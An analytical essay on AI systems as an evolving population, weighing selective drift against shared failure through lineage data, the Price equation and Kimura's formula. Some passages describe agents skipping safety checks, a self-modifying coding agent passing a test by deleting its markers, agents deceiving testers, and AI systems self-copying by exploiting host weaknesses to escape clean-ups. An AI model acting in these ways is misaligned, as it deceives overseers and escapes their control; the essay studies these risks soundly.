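# Does Limiting Variation Among AI Systems Trade Evolutionary Drift for Shared Failure?

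## The proposed trade and the ideas behind it

Natural selection changes a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates. Some biologists and AI researchers expect AI systems (models together with the instructions, memory and tools they run with) to form such a population, and fear that the systems that spread most will not be the ones that serve people best. One remedy is to limit how much AI systems may vary, since selection requires differences. But members of a uniform population share their weaknesses, so one fault can make them all fail together, a problem familiar from farming and engineering.

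In a hypothetical case, a thousand organisations each run an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, to answer customers, pay invoices and maintain software. Each organisation has modified its agent, for example by training it further on company records, rewriting its instructions or letting it accumulate notes from past jobs. These changes have made a hundred of the agents slightly more likely to skip a check when doing so saves time. Those agents work faster, so other organisations copy them. If every organisation renews its agent each quarter, and each faster agent is 1.2 times as likely to be copied as each of the others, the hundred become about five hundred in three years, even though nobody chose to spread the skipping of checks.

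If all thousand organisations instead use exact copies of one approved model, with the same instructions and tools, and changes are forbidden, copying a neighbour's agent alters nothing because the agents are identical. The risk is that the copies fail together. Suppose each agent fails on one day in a hundred. If the modified versions fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and there is practically never a day when fifty fail. If the exact copies always fail together, none fail on ninety-nine days in a hundred, and all thousand fail on the remaining day. The average is ten failures a day in both cases. Real populations lie between these extremes, since exact copies meet different inputs and modified versions often descend from the same model.

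### How AI systems come to differ

The deepest differences between AI systems come from training their models separately. A developer who trains a model from scratch chooses the data, architecture and method, and ends up with a unique set of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Few developers can afford to do this for frontier models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think it likely for this reason that many AI agents will be built on a small number of similar models.

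Most other developers start from an existing model. Fine-tuning continues training that model's parameters on material for a particular task. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, describe the result as a tree in which the original model is the root and each fine-tuned version is the child of the model it started from and can have children of its own. Training an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the existing ones, takes less computation. Quantization stores the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on smaller machines. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, so the child has several parents and the family is no longer a tree.

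In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Google trained two small Gemma-2 models on the predictions of a larger one, and Meta made two small Llama-3.2 models by pruning a larger model and then distilling. Developers can also distill from another company's model. *Darwin Family* (2026) documents a collection of models made by merging publicly available ones. The collection's developers also fine-tuned an open model on reasoning they obtained through the public interface of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model can therefore descend from another even if its developers never had access to the other model's parameters.

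Agents keep diverging after training ends. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools and code among the things that can persist from one agent to the next. They cite Continual Harness, a recent experiment in which an agent refined its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

A lineage is a model and everything derived from it by copying, further training, merging or distillation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the lineages on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, which held 1.86 million at the time. One modest family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the eighteen have children of their own, and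 the remaining 128 members all descend from those two.

Related models resembled one another more than random pairs did, but two fine-tuned children of one parent were, unexpectedly, more alike on average than either was to the parent. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptive records (licence, language, task and the like) rather than behaviour, so this is indirect evidence that developers tend to modify a model in the same directions. A thousand modified agents may therefore vary much less than their number implies. Separate ancestry doesn't guarantee difference either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports a test of whether an internal arrangement common to small language models came from shared lineage. Two models trained from scratch, without a teacher, ranked above both distilled Llama models in that test.

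Lineage is also hard to check from outside. Developers on model-sharing platforms report a model's parent voluntarily, and nobody verifies what they report. Ogawa and colleagues built a method that infers parentage without access to the models' parameters. It identified the right parent for 74% of models when they could test it on the examples used in fine-tuning.

Proposals to limit variation mostly target how AI systems are copied and modified. In the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material and reshaping selection pressures. The control over AI reproduction they propose would have to be centralised and complete, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Rana and Singh would require lineage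 records and signed, revocable variants, and would bar systems from deploying themselves unsupervised. None of these measures by itself puts everyone on one model, as in the limiting case of the thousand exact copies.

### Three conditions for selection, and two kinds of drift

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates them for AI:

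- Variation: the systems in use differ from one another.
- Retention: newer systems resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Differential fitness: some kinds of system spread faster than others.

Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, only a correlation between parents and offspring, so his argument also applies to culture and software. It does not require competition for scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

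The 1970 wording unnecessarily requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the counterexample. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring they leave. Similarly, if organisations reward speed for a year, that is enough to multiply the agents that skip checks, whatever organisations reward the year after.

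Retention is easy to satisfy. Hendrycks counts customised versions of old agents, imitation of their behaviour, and even training from scratch when developers reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. Fitness means only the rate at which a system is copied, deployed or imitated, so an agent that merely appears useful may be as fit as one that is. Selection happens largely through ordinary choices. Hammond and colleagues point to developers, consumers and regulators, whose decisions determine which models people use, ban or copy. The Price equation expresses these ideas mathematically. How close AI is to a dangerous form of this evolution is disputed. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that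 even human-controlled breeding can go wrong.

Selection among systems stops if any one of the conditions fails, and limits on variation target the first. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks describes variation as the fuel that natural selection consumes and says each new AI model adds to it.

The word "drift" is confusing in this debate because it has two nearly opposite meanings. People who warn that AI systems will drift usually mean that the systems' average traits will shift in some direction because people copy systems with certain traits more than others. This is selective drift, and the spread of the check-skipping agents is an example. Geneticists use "drift" alone to mean change through chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates the difference with an urn of coloured balls. Picking out balls of a certain colour is selection. If someone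 draws a small handful blindfolded instead, its mix of colours may well differ from the urn's by chance, and over many generations such accidents can remove a type from a population altogether.

Random drift of this sort is stronger in small populations, so a rule that leaves only a few lineages may weaken selective drift while strengthening random drift. The proposed trade concerns selective drift. Laufer and colleagues use "drift" in another sense, for the consistent direction in which traits change between a model and its derivatives, such as from restrictive licences to permissive ones. This is different from both chance and differences in how often people copy a model.

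### Both halves of the trade in one paper

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI agents. An agent is selfish in this sense if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks begins with two invented stories. In the hopeful one, a laboratory finds a safe algorithm for human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages rivals, so the good intentions of a few researchers shape nearly all such AI. In the other, users adapt many different agents to their own tasks. Some firms weaken the instruction not to break the law to one not to get caught, and the agents with looser rules outperform the rest and multiply.

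These are the thousand copies and the thousand versions again, with one thing missing. The hopeful story stipulates that the dominant algorithm is safe, so the question of a flaw in every copy never arises. (Hendrycks considers the story highly improbable anyway, though for other reasons.)

The missing drawback appears a few pages later, in the section that makes variation a condition of selection. Hendrycks cites the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in a population, then says that variation also limits cascading errors and decorrelates risks. Farmers plant mixed seed so that a single disease cannot wipe out a field, and investors diversify for a similar reason. On this account, variation both speeds up selection and guards against collapse.

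Hendrycks uses the passage to argue that we should expect varied AI populations, because they will survive and propagate better than uniform ones. That resilience benefits organisations that depend on their agents, but not people trying to shut down agents that have gone wrong.

In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop, often a single variety, across a whole field or district, so a disease that can attack one plant can attack them all. In AI, it means that many users rely on one system, or on systems so alike that they fail on the same occasions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have analysed this problem for firms that share a hiring algorithm.

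Hammond and colleagues also cover both dangers, in adjoining sections. They warn that agents built on a few similar models will share failure modes, security holes and biases, and they suggest diversifying the agents and their underlying models as one remedy. Their next section describes how undesirable dispositions can become more common as people keep some agents and discard others. Unless accompanied by some other measure, diversifying the agents would supply variation for that selection process.

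### The claim under test

The claim is that, if the number of AI systems in use and each system's failure rate stay the same, a rule that reduces variation among the systems makes selection shift their average traits more slowly but makes joint failures more common. In a joint failure, several systems fail on the same occasion. Failure correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the systems tend to fail together. It is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together, as in the two idealised cases of the thousand organisations.

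Selective drift and joint failure both depend on variation, though not necessarily on the same variation. Selective drift needs heritable differences. If an agent loses its notes at the end of each job, the notes make it differ from its neighbours, but selection cannot build on that difference. Joint failure depends on differences that affect when a system fails, and two agents with different manners towards customers may still fail on the same invoice. Judging the trade requires three pieces of information.

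- How much selective drift the limit avoids. A single approved model ends selection among rival versions, but the approvers still choose its successor, and if they choose whichever model sells best then selection continues through them. Incomplete control has a further problem, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares to antibiotic resistance: it selects most strongly for whatever escapes it.
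- How much correlation the limit adds. This depends on the starting point. If the thousand modified agents share an ancestor, or if developers trained them on overlapping data, ρ is probably well above 0 already, and a move to exact copies adds only the remainder.
- How many failures a disaster takes. With the figures used earlier, suppose that one failed agent is enough. A thousand independent versions then produce a disaster almost every day, and the exact copies on one day in a hundred. If a disaster takes five hundred failures at once, the copies still produce one on one day in a hundred, and the independent versions practically never do.

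## How variation lets selection change a population of AI systems

Anyone who knows the traits and copying rates of the AI systems in use can calculate how far selection will shift their average in one round of copying, and how much less it would shift if the systems varied less. The formula is the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Nothing in it is specific to genes, as Hendrycks points out, so it applies equally to software:

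Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × δ) / w̄

- z is a lineage's trait, expressed as a number, such as how often its agents skip a safety check. z̄ is the average over all systems in use, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
- w is fitness, the number of copies each system leaves in the next round, and w̄ is its average.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. To find it, take each lineage's distance from the average in w and in z, multiply the two distances, and average the products. It is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies.
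- δ is the difference between a lineage's new version and the version before it. E means "average", so the last part of the equation, the transmission term, is the typical change between versions, with more weight on lineages that leave more copies.

In a hypothetical population, three equally common lineages of agents cut safety corners on 10%, 20% and 30% of jobs. Cutting more corners makes agents faster, and each agent leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 copies respectively. The average corner-cutting rate is 0.2 and the average number of copies is 1.1. Multiplying each lineage's differences from these two averages gives 0.01, 0 and 0.01, and the mean of these products is the covariance, 0.0067. Dividing the covariance by 1.1 gives a rise of about 0.006 in the average corner-cutting rate. Counting agents gives the same result, because the lineages' shares change from a third each to 30.3%, 33.3% and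 36.4%, which raises the average rate from 0.2 to 0.206.

In this example, an extra 0.1 of corner-cutting always brings an extra 0.1 copies. When the slope is constant, the covariance equals the slope times the variance of the trait. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so halving every system's distance from the mean cuts the rise to a quarter.

| Lineages | Corner-cutting rates | Copies per agent | Rise in the average |
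|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.0061 |
| Half the spread, same slope | 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 1.05, 1.1, 1.15 | 0.0015 |
| Half the spread, same copying rates | 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.0030 |
| Without the middle lineage | 0.1, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.0091 |
| Identical lineages | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0 |
| Original three, equal copying | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0 |

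The slope may not stay constant. If organisations choose by rank, say by taking whichever system tops a table of speeds, a small lead can win as many copies as a big one, and halving the spread only halves the rise in the average. Removing a lineage can also increase variation. Without the middle lineage, which was closest to the average, the remaining two vary more than the three did, and the average rises one and a half times as fast. Copying all lineages at the same rate stops selection as completely as making them identical would, but keeps all the variation.

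Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. If the three original lineages keep their copying rates for twelve rounds, the average reaches 0.26. By then it is rising by only 0.0034 a round, because most agents belong to the lineage that cuts the most corners. The average can't rise above 0.3 without new variants.

Fisher's 1930 theorem is the special case where the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so selection raises average fitness by Var(w)/w̄ in each round. In the example, this increases the average from 1.1 copies to about 1.106. Fisher was writing about genes, and the variance in his theorem includes only the part that offspring reliably inherit.

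Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem for the claim that adaptation is proportional to variation, but the theorem concerns only heritable variation in fitness. If a thousand agents all treat customers differently but leave equally many copies, their differences contribute nothing. The theorem also doesn't imply that average fitness rises. Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had described only the direct effect of selection, with the surroundings held constant. If a thousand organisations always run one agent each, the average agent leaves exactly one copy per round, because its rivals improve as well. And since fitness is only a rate of copying, the theorem has no bearing on whether fitter agents are better for anyone.

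### Change without selection

When all lineages are identical, the covariance is zero, but the transmission term can still change the average, and a limit on variation can't prevent that. Suppose every agent cuts corners at a rate of 0.2, and the developer's next update, intended to make the agents quicker, raises the rate to 0.21. The average has risen by 0.01, more than selection among three different lineages raised it.

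Training can produce such a push without anyone intending it. Hendrycks observes that people who reward a model for being right are in practice rewarding it for agreeing with what they believe is right. When they are mistaken, training moves the model towards their mistakes, and if everyone uses the same model, everyone's agents shift in the same direction.

The transmission term can also work against selection. If the developers of the three original lineages retrain each new version to lower its rate of corner-cutting by 0.01, the average rate falls by about 0.004 a round, even though the worst lineage still spreads fastest.

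In real model families, changes between versions mostly go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. The twenty most common licences can be ordered so that 84% of the changes go from an earlier licence in the order to a later one, whereas random changes would go back and forth between any two licences about equally often. The child's task differed from the parent's in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. Derived models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong tendency towards English, and their documentation was on average about half as long.

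The licence figures resemble Hendrycks's story of firms that loosen the rules they give their agents. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too. When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model carries a different licence, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions. Developers apparently drop inherited restrictions even when doing so may breach the original terms. However, a model with a looser licence doesn't necessarily behave more loosely.

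All of these figures come from comparing parent models with their own children, so they estimate the transmission term. They show that a trait can move steadily in one direction across thousands of model families even if no family produces more descendants than another.

### How quickly a population adapts

The Price equation covers a single round of selection. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to find out how long adaptation takes over many rounds. Individuals in the model choose between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and only the individuals who chose it reproduce. Every member of a lineage inherits the same probability, f, of choosing the first action. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, the probability that the first action succeeds, so the fastest-growing lineages hedge by splitting their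 members between the two actions.

Then the environment changes. The first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. A small minority already behaves optimally, with f at 0.6, while everyone else is still at 0.4. Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by "growth regret", the expected logarithmic growth that a population forgoes in each generation by not behaving optimally:

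R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a lineage stuck at 0.4, the divergence is 0.081, which is also the adapted lineage's growth advantage per generation.

If individuals can't change the behaviour they inherit, the population adapts only as the adapted minority takes over. When that minority's initial share, q, is small, the expected time this takes grows like log(1/q)/0.081. If one individual in 10,000 is adapted at the start, the population needs about 145 generations to reduce its regret by 99%. The population never adapts if it starts with no adapted individuals, because the model has no mutation.

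The case for limiting variation is strongest when the environment rewards a trait we don't want to spread. Even then, only removing the trait altogether stops its spread, and keeping it rare causes only a short delay. Each tenfold reduction in its initial share adds about 28 generations, so making it a hundred times rarer adds about 57.

AI systems can also acquire new behaviour and pass it on. In a second version of the model, the maladapted lineage closes a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation by learning, and its descendants inherit the improvement. Reaching the same threshold now takes 22 generations, and the initial rarity of the adapted lineage hardly affects that number. In the Price equation, the transmission term now accounts for most of the change, while the covariance term shrinks as learning makes the two lineages more alike.

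Lo and Zhao then add search to the learning lineage. In each generation, the lineage generates n variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the best, and learning continues from there. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. One variant per generation cuts the adaptation time to 6.2 generations, two to 4.9, five to 4.1 and ten to 3.9. More variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. If a variant could in principle close the whole gap, the gain from search would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit. With the limit of half, the gain has a ceiling, and even unlimited variants wouldn't double the long-run rate achieved with one.

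However, much of the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes from assuming that every variant is an improvement, so even a single variant helps when there are no others to choose from. Real modifications often make things worse, so the number of variants to choose from would probably matter more in practice than it does in these figures.

Search variants also differ from the variation that a limit on deployed systems would remove. They exist briefly, inside the process that produces the next version, and the agent discards all but one. As an example of search at scale, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. A rule that required every organisation to use one approved model would still let that model's developer search among as many candidates for the next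 model as its resources allowed.

If a faulty evaluator aims search and learning at the wrong value of f, regret measured against that value still falls as fast as it would with the right one, and more variants still speed it up. But regret measured against the true optimum levels off above zero. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. One descendant scored perfectly on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

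In the model, the population eventually recovers because the minority that behaves correctly outgrows the lineage with the wrong target. Recovery is slower when the error is smaller. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the correct value is 0.60, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that the population's regret ultimately falls by about 1% a generation, compared with 15% when the competing lineage stays at 0.40. If every system descends from the misdirected lineage, the population cannot recover, because it has no correct minority to replace that lineage.

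So variation can produce a bad direction of change or correct one, but it corrects one only if selection follows real outcomes. In the model, selection always does, because individuals who choose the wrong action leave no offspring. Organisations that copy whichever agent scores best on the same faulty test would select for the error instead of correcting it.

### Which traits competition spreads

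How much it matters to avoid selective drift depends on which traits go with high fitness. Hendrycks expects the covariance between fitness and selfish behaviour in the Price equation to be positive, for several reasons. An agent with looser rules has more options, so it will sometimes succeed where a stricter one can't. An agent deeply embedded in a firm's operations is inconvenient to switch off, so it is more likely to be running a year later. Hendrycks also sees people losing oversight at each step in the long-term development of AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, but developers replaced such systems with learned ones that perform better and are much harder to understand. On this view, a careful developer doesn't change the outcome, because less careful ones will build agents that outcompete the careful developer's.

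Hendrycks argues that nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural rather than artificial selection, even though people choose which AI systems to build and keep, because people under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. To dismiss the force of selection, one would have to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there won't be many different agents and that there won't be much competition. Limiting variation is an attempt to prevent there being many different agents.

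The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think very little follows from this. Wild animals and farm animals both meet those conditions. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders have made dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks starts from the broad meaning of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

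The two cases differ in who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other language models. People also try to weed out systems that deceive or grab power. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domestication with safety, because the traits depend on what the breeders want. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

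They also argue that competition between breeders needn't make things worse. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

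These examples show that the covariance can be negative, but they depend on the trait being visible. A crash is public, and investigators can usually trace it to a cause. An organisation that copies its neighbour's agent sees that the agent is fast but may never learn that it skips checks. Breeders can't select against a trait they can't see, and it will spread anyway if it goes along with one they want. Boudry and Friederich consider the opacity of AI systems, and reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity and sometimes produced poisonous crops, such as potatoes, but that this didn't make the selection blind in the way that produces selfishness.

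That may be right about selfishness in the everyday sense, a drive to survive and dominate. But Hendrycks's definition is wider and requires no such drive, and the check-skipping agents fit only that definition. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that a market will produce agents that seek power, but those reasons are less reassuring about agents that do their work badly without being noticed.

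Deception is a harder case because an agent that understood the selection criteria could behave well during testing and escape developers' notice. Boudry and Friederich object that only an agent that was already selfish would have a motive to do this, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, deceptive tendencies would have to build up over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against them.

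### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in an April 2026 *PNAS* paper. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the paper's examples of ecosystem scenarios include Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, although no one had set out to produce either.

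The three researchers think that AI development is gradually moving from breeding towards an ecosystem, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign. Boudry considers that example breeding, because its agents reproduce according to their scores on programming tests that people chose.

They also argue that the comparison with farm animals fails because farmers select for traits that have no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may well affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This example is narrow, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while developers now select agents for their ability to get things done in the outside world.

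Another dispute concerns who the breeders are. When developers release a model's parameters, thousands of users can copy and modify it for their own aims, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that later uses the model may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that plant and animal breeding was always decentralised, and that many breeders with different preferences make it less likely that all AI systems end up with one bad trait, just as dog breeders with different preferences produced many kinds of dog. If Boudry is right, variety among the people doing the choosing weakens selective drift, because their choices partly cancel out, and a rule that forced them all to choose alike could strengthen it. But choices cancel out only where preferences differ, and nearly everyone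 prefers a faster and cheaper agent.

Boudry concedes more about imperfect control. Suppose 10,000 agents are copying themselves without permission, and 100 of them happen to be able to hide from a clean-up. The clean-up removes 95% of the rest, which leaves 595 agents and raises the share that can hide from 1% to 17%. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 and a second clean-up is equally effective, the share reaches 80%. If the first clean-up had removed only half of the detectable agents, the share would have risen to just 2%. Unless control is perfect, more thorough control selects more strongly for escape, though it also leaves far fewer agents in the meantime.

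A ban on unapproved variants is a control of this kind. It would remove the variants that inspectors can recognise and leave those that pass for approved copies, so the population would look more uniform than it was.

Boudry nevertheless doubts that escaped AI systems would bring disaster. Computer viruses are the closest existing comparison. Some alter their own code, yet defenders have kept up with them for decades. Parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. Boudry expects a long arms race in which people use well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the others.

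Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary in PNAS, and Müller and colleagues published their reply in July 2026. They worry about human-controlled breeding because people can judge a complex system only by its observed behaviour, and tests of behaviour are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. A test of 10,000 jobs will miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 jobs about nine times in ten. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it could let an ecosystem get started. Given the stakes, they want regulators to act before the evidence is conclusive.

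In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders have always judged animals by appearances and still managed to domesticate them. But AI differs in scale, because a model with a rare and dangerous flaw may be running in a million places at once, whereas a dog with such a flaw is a single animal.

Boudry argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings belongs to a lineage that spread because the deception worked, whereas nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it misleads anyone. That is true of a single conversation but less clearly true of a lineage of models, since users may keep a model that flatters them and drop one that doesn't. Boudry can reply that developers retrain models when they catch them misleading people, which would work against deception. One could measure which effect is larger.

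Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents and regard blind selection among AI systems as dangerous, but they disagree about how close such selection is.

### Copying rates in real model families

Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without measurable thresholds. The Price equation at least shows what to measure: how many copies each lineage leaves, and how its copying rate relates to the traits people worry about.

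Some models are copied far more than others. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child on Hugging Face, and almost 120 million pairs of siblings. By those figures the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings, so a small number of parents account for a very large share of the children. Differences in fitness between models are therefore far larger than the 10% steps in the example of the three lineages.

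A model's fitness also depends on what counts as copying. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded was one that detects explicit images. Developers evidently choose models to build on differently from how firms choose models to use, so selection can push the models being modified and the models in use in different directions.

These counts supply w, but not a z that matters for safety, because Hugging Face doesn't record traits such as how often a model skips a check. Unequal copying alone doesn't produce selective drift, since popular models may owe their success to good timing or a famous developer. To estimate the covariance, researchers would have to run the same behavioural tests on many models, popular and obscure, and compare each model's results with its number of descendants. They would also have to compare each child with its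 parent, because a trait that fine-tuning introduces will keep spreading under any limit that doesn't restrict fine-tuning.

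## Chance and inherited flaws when few lineages remain

A regulator could limit variation by allowing fewer lineages. That would usually slow selective drift but strengthen random drift, and a short formula gives the size of the second effect.

Suppose a share p of lineages have a certain flaw, and n lineages survive through a process that has nothing to do with the flaw. On average the flawed share among the survivors is still p, but in any one case it may be higher or lower. Its variance is

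p(1 − p)/n

and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from p, is the square root of that. If p is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.03 for a hundred lineages and 0.15 for four. With a hundred survivors, the flawed share usually stays between 4% and 16%. With four, there is a 66% chance that no survivor has the flaw, a 29% chance that one does and a 5% chance that at least half do.

As the number of lineages falls, selection slows much less than random drift grows. On average, n survivors keep a fraction 1 − 1/n of the original variance in the trait, so four lineages keep three-quarters of it. Repeated rounds reduce it more. If each new set of four descends from the last by the same random draw, an average of about 6% of the variance remains after ten rounds, compared with 90% for a hundred lineages. But by then, in at least 97% of the four-lineage populations, either every lineage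 has the flaw or none does.

If flawed and sound lineages are equally likely to leave descendants, the probability that the flaw eventually becomes universal equals its starting share. This is because all lineages eventually descend from one of the originals, and each original is equally likely to be that ancestor. Having fewer lineages doesn't change the probability, but it shortens the process roughly in proportion, which leaves less time to notice the flaw. Random drift doesn't make flawed systems more common on average, but if a tenth of systems are flawed at the start, there is a one-in-ten chance that all of them eventually will be.

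The number of lineages does change the odds when people copy flawed systems less often. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximate probability that a trait with starting share p becomes universal:

u = (1 − e^(−2nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2ns))

Here s is the trait's proportional advantage in copying, which is negative for a flaw that puts users off. If flawed lineages leave 5% fewer copies and start as 10% of the population, the flaw takes over a population of a hundred lineages in less than 0.01% of cases. With four lineages it takes over in 8% of cases, almost as often as it would if users didn't avoid it. *Longevity and the drift barrier* gives the rule of thumb that a harmful mutation can spread through a population if its disadvantage is smaller than 1/n. That threshold is 1% for a hundred lineages and 25% for four.

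### How a flaw spreads along with a skill

When a population descends from a few individuals, any rare traits those individuals carried become common. Biologists call this the founder effect. In a related process, hitchhiking, a harmful mutation spreads because it sits in the same genome as a useful one.

Drift and shared failure can both happen when developers choose a model to build on. Suppose a developer compares ten models and picks the one that programs best. That model also approves invoices on which someone has altered the account number, but none of the tests involve invoices. Thousands of firms then fine-tune the model, and their agents inherit the flaw along with the skill.

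*From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) explains that hitchhiking is strongest where recombination is rare. Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, lets a useful gene separate from a harmful neighbour. AI developers mostly copy models whole. Merging models is the closest equivalent to sexual reproduction, and Laufer and colleagues found it considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model.

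Cowperthwaite and colleagues simulated populations of a thousand self-copying RNA molecules and found another way for harmful mutations to become universal. In more than half of the cases where a harmful mutation spread to the whole population, later mutations had made it beneficial. Something similar could happen if developers adapt their tools to a model's flaw, so that a corrected model works worse with those tools.

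Careful breeding doesn't prevent hitchhiking, as dairy farming shows. Breeders used the Holstein bull Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, so widely for artificial insemination that he had over 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters. Chief carried a damaged copy of a gene called APAF1. Embryos with two damaged copies die, but animals with one are healthy, so breeders could not have seen the flaw by looking at Chief or most of his daughters. *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health* estimates that the flaw caused nearly 500,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over three decades.

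The effective population of Holsteins is far smaller than the number of animals because breeders rely on a few prominent bulls, according to *Four novel candidate causal variants for deficient homozygous haplotypes in Holstein cattle*. The same correction applies to AI when lineages have unequal shares of the systems in use, so n in the variance formula becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If one lineage supplies 900 of 1,000 agents and 100 other lineages supply one each, the effective number of lineages is about 1.2, not 101. A rule that permits many lineages therefore does little to reduce random drift if most users choose the same one.

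OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case of hitchhiking in the company's own models. It traces their growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward meant to encourage a playful style also tended to score answers higher if they contained creature words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew in answers given without the Nerdy instructions, and the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples of it. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did.

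### Inheritance through generated data

Fine-tuning from a shared base is the most obvious way for a flaw to spread, but distillation can also carry flaws between models that different companies built. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that distilled models had more weaknesses in common than the models they were made from did.

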